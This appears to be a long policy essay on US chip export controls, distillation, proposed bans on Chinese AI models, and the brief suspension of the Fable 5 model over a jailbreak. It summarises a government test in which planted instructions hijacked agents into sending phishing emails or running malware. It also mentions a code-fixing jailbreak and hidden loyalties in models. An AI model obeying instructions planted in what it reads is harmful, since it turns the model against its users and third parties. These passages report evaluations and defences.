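Chinese companies may try to divide their work among many unconnected data centers, each below the limit. This would be difficult for training, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but fairly easy for running a finished model, because each chip or small group of chips can serve different users. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may train at home and run their models abroad. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can also still legally build data centers in the United States and use them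 from China. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on remote access into law, making them harder for a later administration to remove.

### Distillation

Chip controls alone cannot prevent distillation. Anthropic argues that tighter controls would still help, because a lab with too few chips could not make good use of the stronger model's answers. But the fewer chips a Chinese company has, the more it gains from distillation, so the controls also increase its incentive to distill.

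EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their rules against distillation, the practice of training other models on their models' outputs. An American startup that breaks those rules could lose a lawsuit, but a lab in Beijing that buys access under false names faces little legal risk. By May 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on distillation, and the White House science office had issued a memo on it. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, and to help American labs share information about them.

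Such a law would need to distinguish theft from ordinary business. Many customers train small models on the outputs of large ones for their own use, and AI companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking permission. The three bills attached to the defense package concern chips and the machines that make them, so distillation would remain the least restricted of the three leaks even if all the bills passed.

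### Withholding chips or selling them

Anthropic wants to withhold Nvidia's chips from China to protect America's lead in AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he also wants America to lead, but he wants to sell the chips. He told Congress in written remarks that Nvidia was determined to help keep the country ahead and should be able to sell to China, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has also argued for keeping Chinese AI on American hardware.

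The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China depends partly on software. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips, and switching to Huawei's takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, Huawei has to persuade them to switch. Cutting off those sales would force them to switch, and their work would improve Huawei's software for later customers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, similarly argues to investors that the controls may help Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could.

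Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily to replace foreign chips through programs that began years before the controls. On this view, Huawei lacks the ability to make enough good chips, and more customers would not give it the machines to do so.

The two sides therefore disagree about facts that evidence could settle:

| Question | Answer that would support withholding | Answer that would support selling |
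|---|---|---|
| What limits Chinese chip production? | Shortages of machines and memory | Too few customers and too little revenue |
| What would Huawei do if Nvidia returned to China? | Keep growing, and export more chips | Lose customers and invest less |
| Would Beijing let companies depend on American chips? | Only until it could replace them | Yes, for many years |
| When will a lead in AI matter most? | Within a few years | Over decades |

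The evidence on production supports withholding chips. Huawei makes only a small fraction of the computing capacity that Nvidia does, and an analysis that Anthropic cites projects that this fraction will halve to 2 percent in 2027. This suggests that four years of controls have not produced a Chinese chip industry able to replace American supplies, although Huawei's output could still be growing, only more slowly than Nvidia's. China also struggles to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need.

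Chinese executives have complained publicly about the chip shortage. Anthropic reports that leading labs call it one of the main limits on their progress and blame export controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said the impact of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge", and dismissed fears that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If that is right, it undermines the case for selling, since China would use American chips and build its own industry anyway. However, an executive who wants permission to import chips has good reason to reassure Beijing about self-sufficiency.

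In August and September 2025, soon after Washington again allowed some chip sales to China, Chinese regulators pressed companies not to buy Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. Chinese leaders were apparently willing to accept fewer chips for a while to avoid depending on the United States. This counts against a strategy that requires such dependence, though earlier American controls probably helped convince them that dependence was dangerous.

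It is also unclear how the dependence created by selling chips to China would help the United States in a crisis. A chip already in a Shanghai data center would keep working after a dispute with Washington. The United States could threaten to stop selling new ones, but carrying out the threat would mean adopting Anthropic's policy after China had already received a large supply. If the United States promised never to stop sales, it would give up most of its leverage.

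Selling American chips to China might not keep Huawei out of other markets. In Anthropic's unfavorable scenario for 2028, Chinese companies meet their needs at home with American chips, which frees Huawei to export its own. Withholding American chips would keep more of Huawei's limited production in China.

Huang told senators that American companies should be allowed to compete with older products, which is a narrower proposal than selling everything. But an older Nvidia chip may still be better than anything China can make in large numbers. A sensible limit would depend on what Chinese companies can already produce, so it would need regular updates and would leave companies unsure about future sales.

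For the next few years, then, the case for withholding chips is stronger. Over a longer period, Nvidia's side could have the stronger case, because if Chinese industry learned to manage without American chips, the United States would lose both the customers and the control. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2028, as Anthropic does, has good reason to accept that risk, and much more reason than someone who expects the change to take 20 years.

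### The Gulf monarchies

People in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar cannot vote out their rulers. The Emirates imprisoned the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in 2017, a year after researchers found that someone had tried to infect his phone with spyware. If chip controls were meant to keep powerful AI from authoritarian governments, these monarchies would be clear candidates for a ban.

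The United States has helped the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy more chips. In May 2025, Trump announced plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Supporters of such deals argue that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that Washington can make them keep the chips away from China. G42 had already cut ties with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Amodei's entente strategy also offers benefits to countries that cooperate with democracies, so a rich monarchy might qualify. But requiring the Emirati government to keep the chips away from China doesn't stop it from using them against dissidents.

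Gulf money has also gone to American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI. In a staff memo that became public in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged that Gulf investment in Anthropic would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX helped lead another in February 2026.

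Amodei can reasonably distinguish taking money from supplying chips. An investor with no say over the company gets only a financial return, while a government with a large data center on its territory might seize the chips or use them for repression. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he names countries with such data centers among the dangers. But his company refused customers with Chinese owners, partly because of what the Chinese government might make them do, and accepted investors owned by other authoritarian governments. This difference makes sense if the main concern is a powerful rival, but it is much harder to defend if the concern is authoritarian rule itself.

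The government's rules appear to reflect the same priority. No Gulf state qualified for an exception under the Diffusion Rule, according to JD Supra's list, but neither did democracies such as India, Poland and Switzerland. The November 2026 rule requires licenses to send chips to Brazil and Indonesia, both of which hold competitive elections, because BIS fears the chips will reach China. The Gulf monarchies also need licenses, but they can get them. The limit on remote access applies to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. Most of those countries have authoritarian governments, but the embargo list does not include Saudi Arabia or the Emirates.

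In practice, Washington bases its chip export decisions on whether a country is a rival or might pass chips to one. Governments have often armed unpleasant allies against more dangerous enemies, and Washington could defend its policy on the same grounds. It would then have to argue that China is dangerous to other countries, and could not rely on China's treatment of its own citizens.

### Whether chip controls reach repression

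The controls could slow some kinds of repression, but they are badly suited to preventing most current police uses of AI. Facial recognition spread across China before there were any broad chip controls, and it needs far less compute than a frontier model. A single server with eight H200s has enough memory to run DeepSeek's R1, and a few such servers might be enough to sort a city's police reports. Even if China had a tenth of its present compute, its police would probably be among the last users to lose access.

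A chip shortage would matter more for the ambitious forms of repression that Amodei fears. If one H100 could run 100 conversations at once, a government would need a million H100s for an AI to talk with 100 million people at the same time. That would take computing capacity away from its companies and armed forces. Chip controls could delay such a program, although better chips and more efficient models would gradually reduce the number of chips needed.

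Controls could do more against coercion abroad, because a great deal of compute helps with searching for flaws in foreign computer networks, running large numbers of AI agents and doing weapons research.

The United States has tried measures aimed more directly at repression. In October 2019, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies because of their role in the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs. The companies survived, partly because they had a huge market at home. But restrictions of this kind depend on what a company does, so Washington could also apply them to companies outside China, such as a supplier of police software in Abu Dhabi.

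## Restrictions at home justified by foreign threats

Governments have cited authoritarian rivals to justify limits on what their own citizens and companies may use, publish or build, as well as chip controls, which mainly restrict what foreigners can buy. Critics object that by imposing such limits at home, a democracy starts to resemble the governments it fears.

The objection can't rule out every restriction, since few people think an engineer should be free to sell missile designs abroad. Five questions help to tell a reasonable restriction from a pretext:

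1. Is the threat specific enough for someone to check?
2. Does the measure reduce it?
3. Would something less restrictive work about as well?
4. Can the people affected challenge the measure before a court?
5. Who gains from it?

Almost any restriction benefits someone, so a troubling answer to the last question is mainly a reason to examine the other four more closely.

### Proposals to ban Chinese models

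American officials were considering action against Chinese AI developers well before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding several of them to its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Americans need a license to export to companies on this list, so a listing would mainly deter American businesses from dealing with the labs, and it could not delete models those businesses had already downloaded. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

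Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning Chinese models in July 2026. American companies were already turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper, and the new one was nearly as good as its American competitors. Officials also discussed limits on government purchases, pressure from regulators and cybersecurity warnings, which could discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. The White House was still considering a ban in late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

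Nvidia and 24 other companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They warned that restrictions could undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Jensen Huang also defended American companies' freedom to use Chinese models (Liang, 2026, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban*).

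The signatories had their own interests. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Nvidia benefits from open models because anyone who runs one needs chips, so the company depends less on a few large customers.

According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had neither listed the Chinese labs nor banned their models by mid-October. In late November, Reuters' *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026) still described Chinese models as gaining ground with American companies.

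Congress considered narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill, still pending in early December, would bar the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, or any model substantially derived from them.

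A government may choose its own software, and an army has good reason to be selective, but these limits would also affect private companies. A startup that built an accounting program on Alibaba's Qwen could not sell it to a federal agency, and it might drop Qwen for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions. The rule on derived models could affect companies that don't know which model their supplier started from.

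### How other countries restricted DeepSeek

Within days of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The same authority had forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month in 2023, so it did not object only to Chinese companies.

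In February 2025, Australia told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices but did not restrict private use. Taiwan also banned DeepSeek in government agencies. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the app had sent prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without users' consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea and resumed them about two months later, after revising its privacy policy.

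These governments acted against an app that sends data to China, or against software on their own machines. A programmer in Milan could still download R1 and run it on an office computer. The South Korean case also shows an advantage of making a specific complaint, since a company can then fix the problem. Moonshot could do nothing to satisfy an American official who objected to Kimi K3 because it was Chinese.

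### Which reasons apply to a downloaded model

Some of the reasons supporters give for restrictions no longer apply when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own computers.

| Reason | Chinese company hosts the model | User runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Applies | Does not apply, unless other software sends the data out |
| Weak safeguards | Applies | Applies |
| Political bias | Applies, through both training and added filters | Applies in part, since the filters are gone |
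| American developers lose sales | Applies | Applies |

The best evidence on safeguards comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. Its September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in material read by agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on American models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

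Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, so the department that oversees CAISI had a preference about which models did better. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests.

CAISI's two findings concern different dangers. Compliance with malicious requests matters when the user is a criminal, and a rule for American businesses would not deter criminals. Users can also strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model. Hijacking an agent harms the company that runs it. That company has every reason to choose a safer model if it knows the risk, so published tests and warnings could achieve much of what a ban would.

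A hidden flaw would be harder to deal with, because a buyer could not be sure that a Chinese model had none of the secret loyalties that Forethought worries about. This is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of weapons and power grids, but a much weaker reason to ban them from low-stakes uses such as answering questions about hotel bookings.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as American models did. Running a model outside China helps somewhat. In the ASPI tests, Qwen answered far more questions on an American company's servers. American courts would also be suspicious of a ban over political bias. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about a copy of the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing for mail the government considered foreign communist propaganda.

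The government has had more success with arguments about data. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, citing the risk that China could collect data on Americans. That reasoning would not cover a model running on a server in the United States. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

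Lost sales are a different kind of harm. If democracies need a lead in AI, they may want their developers to earn enough to pay for the next generation of models. But a ban would protect only the American market, while customers in Brazil or Indonesia could go on using Kimi K3. American businesses that switched to more expensive models would bear the cost. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the proposals as a defense of American dominance. Beijing has an interest in that interpretation, but it is hard to dismiss when the stated reason for a ban is lost sales.

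Some officials also wanted to punish Chinese labs for distillation. Anthropic has since taken its own steps against it. Zhou reports that in October 2026 the company introduced a system to detect mass copying and stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says these and other measures cut the reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. David Sacks suggested that such defenses could reduce the need for the government to step in.

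A general ban on Chinese models would therefore do badly on the test. The most specific reason for it no longer applies when users run the model themselves, and narrower measures could handle most of the other risks. American companies that sell closed models would benefit most clearly, though their absence from Nvidia's letter does not show that they wanted a ban. The limits on government use are much easier to defend, at least where they apply to sensitive systems rather than every product a contractor sells.

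### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The same fear of foreign misuse led the government to act against an American company's models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, its new public model, or Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity model on which Fable 5 is based. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

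Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic said that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

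Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Its models could be very useful to hackers, as Mythos Preview had shown in April, and the company added safeguards before the government lifted the order. But the government never published evidence that would let an outsider decide who was right. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

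The legal basis was also weak. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a license for a certain export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order, however, also applied to people in other countries, such as a nurse in Norway. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

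Both require an export. American law treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Someone who downloads a model's weights clearly receives the technology, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and BIS had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to access to the technology, because a foreign lab can distill the model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the rules treat ordinary software differently. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like a program's original code from the finished program, but giving a foreigner the finished program does not count as a deemed export under the rules. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more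 than the possibility of reverse engineering.

Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on June 23. A week later, Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

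Export controls are hard to challenge in court even when they last longer. Congress exempted them from the law that normally lets people ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision by a federal agency. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the government's powers, but a case can take months, and a new model may be out of date by then.

The best defense of the order is that officials had to act before they could be certain. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the argument that a government should stop the export first and settle the technical questions later. That makes sense if a foreign intelligence service might break into a hospital network the next day. It is a weaker explanation for why the order lasted 18 days and covered the citizens of close allies. Commerce could have restricted users in the countries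 named in its own rule, or given Anthropic a few days to block the jailbreak.

Chinese developers may have gained the most from the order. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. A bank in Singapore that lost Fable 5 overnight has reason to prefer a model that Washington cannot turn off, and open-weight Chinese models are among the few available.

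### A testing framework nobody can read

Ten days before that order, Trump had signed the executive order on testing frontier models. It asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for up to 30 days of classified testing and stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration finalized the testing framework in early August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

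Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. No rule requires companies to get the government's approval before releasing an AI model, but Anthropic's experience showed what could happen to a company that released one without it. Two weeks after the June 12 order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely only after the administration approved it in July. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

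Rozenshtein, a law professor and Lawfare writer, described the June order as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts. The complaint comes from both sides of politics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion as Conner, who works for the liberal Center for American Progress. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

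In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to its text, or whether participating companies could share their models with other governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The government can keep its test questions secret without hiding which models it tests, how it decides, or how a company can appeal. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code without revealing how they choose whom to audit. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, and a list of successful attacks would help hackers.

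Testing before release could reduce a real danger by giving hospitals and banks time to fix flaws before criminals can look for them. It is less clear whether the government can do it well. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration had cut a third of the staff at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that helps set up the tests. It also asks what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and a developer still disagree.

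Calling the framework "voluntary" makes it harder to challenge in court. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in a statute. But a company that delays its model after a phone call has no order to challenge. It could refuse and wait to be punished, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, though few companies would want to go through that.

The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, though outsiders cannot confirm this because the text is secret. If the purpose is to catch dangerous hacking abilities before they spread, the exemption is backward, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. It might do little harm now, since the best American open-weight model is about six months behind the best closed ones, and a rule that covered only the most capable models would leave it out even without an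 exemption. The exemption would make a difference only when an American open-weight model reached the frontier, which is when testing would matter most.

Commercial policy is a more likely reason for such an exemption. Officials want American companies to offer an alternative to cheap Chinese models, and a testing delay could hold them back. Nvidia and the developers it supports would benefit from the exemption. Reuters reported in November that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had personally intervened in Nvidia's decision to reinstate Huang as chief executive because they were convinced that only he protected American open-weight models.

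### Capabilities that nobody can take back

Defenders of these powers can answer that some mistakes are permanent, so a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late. If the government wrongly withdraws a model, the developer loses some revenue and customers are annoyed, but access can be restored within days, whereas no court can get back the published weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so controls have to work earlier.

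This is a strong argument for checking very capable open-weight models before their release. It does little to justify banning Kimi K3, whose weights are already on computers around the world. An American ban would mainly change who can legally use them.

The June order falls in between. Anthropic kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on computers it controlled and could turn them off within hours, but what people learned from the models could still spread. A hacker who finds a flaw in a bank's software keeps that knowledge after losing access to the model, and a lab that has collected millions of answers can keep training on them. That risk could justify a brief suspension, but only if the jailbreak gave hackers something they could not get elsewhere.

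The argument from permanence is therefore strongest for the models that the testing framework reportedly exempts. It also needs a limit, because almost any new model might have a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed. Anthropic warned that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it withdrew a model over every narrow jailbreak.

### What a less accountable government could do

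A government that can delay a model for security reasons can delay it for other reasons too. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the best AI before an election, and denies the Democrats the same status. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Under a secret framework, the public might never find out. These cases are hypothetical, but according to Judge Lin, the Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

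The government could also influence what models tell people. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration that controls a lab's access to revenue can demand concessions, and that these could come to restrict speech. In China, where developers must also test their models before release, the test questions cover peaceful demonstrations as well as crime. With a reason to keep testing, an American official could press a lab to make its model kinder to the president without a new law.

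The United States still has protections that China lacks. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter within four days, a company sued within two weeks, and members of Congress questioned Kessler in public. But journalists had to get the letter from someone. A future administration might keep its letters secret for longer, and by then companies may have learned to settle such matters privately.

Anthropic believes the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee court review and perhaps give itself the power to overrule a restriction. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

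Film censorship law provides a model for such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to stop a film had to go to court quickly and prove the case there, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue. A similar rule for AI would have let Commerce suspend Fable 5 on the evening of June 12, but would then have required the department to show a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, what the jailbreak could do that GPT-5.5 could not.

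## The claim that regulation would hand China the lead

Opponents of AI regulation often make the race argument, that the time needed for court hearings, safety tests and audits would give China the advantage. Manning (2025) writes in *AI Arms Race 01*, a newsletter from the American Security Project think tank, that the United States can't regulate its way to dominance in AI, "but we could certainly regulate ourselves out of it".

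The argument sounds like a single claim, but it is a chain of five:

1. A rule costs AI developers money or time.
2. The cost slows progress at the frontier.
3. The slowdown is large compared with the American lead.
4. China uses the slowdown to catch up or pull ahead.
5. The harm from China's gain is greater than the benefit of the rule.

The argument can fail at any step. A rule may cost almost nothing if it requires companies to publish a safety policy they have already written. An expensive rule may not affect frontier research, for example if it governs how hospitals use AI. Losing a week matters little to a country that is several months ahead. China may gain less than expected if its developers depend on copying American models. And a rule that narrows the lead may still be worth having if it prevents a disaster.

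### From Vance's speech to the June order

Vice President JD Vance argued against regulation at the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025. The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* quotes his warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". According to The Washington Times (2025), he also said that winning the future of AI would take power plants and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety". Arbel and Tokson quote a starker remark, in which Vance feared that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

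That July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep their lead. It told agencies to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, to review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. *How the White House's action plan aims to build AI leadership* describes the plan's exemptions from environmental laws, faster approvals and use of federal land for building.

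But the plan also described slow adoption, especially in large organizations, as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of models or tools. It listed distrust of AI and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes. If that is right, some rules would help the United States compete.

In the summer of 2025, the administration also tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, at first by tying states' broadband money to compliance (IAPP, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Dorsey (2025) welcomed the result in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation.

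By 2026, members of Congress were combining preemption with federal rules. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and it drew opposition from House Democrats and labor unions (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A Senate draft reported in September went further, combining an override of state laws with a legal duty of care for AI companies and government power to block unsafe models (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

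Regular audits and a possible veto on releases would not be light regulation. The complaint behind these drafts is that there are too many regulators, not that any regulation would hand China the lead. The Trump administration has also challenged state rules in court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive but that a federal standard is possible.

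In May 2026 the race argument delayed even a voluntary program. Trump declined to sign an executive order that would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them. The Washington Times (2026) quotes his concern that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he reportedly changed his mind about signing after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The order he signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), cut the period to 30 days.

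Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* shows that the May draft, like the June order, ruled out mandatory licensing, though some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. A company that thought it would lose the lead because of the 90 days could have declined to take part. The best defense of Trump's caution is that voluntary programs can become mandatory. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) warned that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, and the government's treatment of Fable 5 ten days later made that warning look reasonable.

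### Europe's delay

In July 2026, the European Union postponed parts of its AI Act that cover "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies people by their faces. For many of these systems, the deadline moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Makers of products that use AI as a safety component had their deadline extended by a year, to August 2028.

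Fear of falling behind played a part in the European Commission's proposal to delay its rules for high-risk AI. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) reported that the proposal followed pushback from large technology companies and that the Commission hoped to boost Europe's competitiveness. A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". But European companies compete with American companies as well as Chinese ones, and wanting to catch up with the American ones has nothing to do with authoritarian misuse.

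There was also a practical reason for the delay. According to the law firm CMS, technical standards and official guidance were late, and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have struggled to comply with unfinished standards, so some delay was likely even without talk of competitiveness.

Europe's July decision to change the AI Act is weak evidence that the race argument is weakening oversight of frontier AI. The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, had already applied since August 2025. The July changes also banned some additional uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) reports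 that industry complained deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained it went too far.

### China's own AI rules

One early reply to the race argument was that China was too far behind for American rules to matter. Helen Toner argued this in Foreign Affairs, according to CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, and added that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research. China has since closed much of the gap, which weakens her reply but makes another possible. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that China caught up during four years when it had the most burdensome AI regulations in the world.

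China began regulating AI in 2021 with rules for recommendation algorithms, then restricted deepfakes. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI had a much larger effect. Before offering a model to the public, a company must register it, screen its training data and put it through the tests on sensitive subjects. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. These requirements go far beyond either version of Trump's order, but within two years DeepSeek had released a model that shook confidence in Silicon Valley.

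In explaining how China caught up, Sheehan gives more weight to its researchers and large technology companies, and doesn't claim that the rules helped. He thinks regulators limited the damage by writing narrow rules quickly and working out the details with companies. China might have caught up sooner without the rules. It also had American models to learn from, an advantage the United States would lack if it had to break new ground under similar rules. Still, China's experience refutes the claim that no country can regulate AI heavily and remain competitive.

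Defenders of the race argument can answer that Chinese rules mainly govern what models output, while American proposals concern what frontier models can do. Sheehan himself writes that the main purpose of the 2023 regulation was to protect censorship. Newer Chinese rules cover psychological harm, job losses and the labeling of AI-generated content, but none of these rules limits a model's general ability. A developer can often satisfy a content rule by adding filters or some extra training late in development, without changing the research behind its next model.

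That answer is good if an American rule would restrict research, for example by requiring a license for each large training run. It is much weaker if the rule would only require a review before release, because Chinese companies also had to wait for officials to examine finished models, sometimes for longer than the 90 days in Trump's May draft.

### A 30-day review and a three-month lead

The cost of a review depends on what the company must stop doing while it waits. As a rough rule:

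days of progress lost = length of the review × share of development that stops

Suppose the United States leads by 90 days, close to Raschka's estimate for December 2026. A company that stopped all development for a 30-day review would use up a third of that lead. If it kept training its next model while the review occupied 5 percent of its staff and chips, it would lose a day and a half, less than 2 percent of the lead. A 90-day review would use up the whole lead if the company stopped development, and four and a half days if it kept training.

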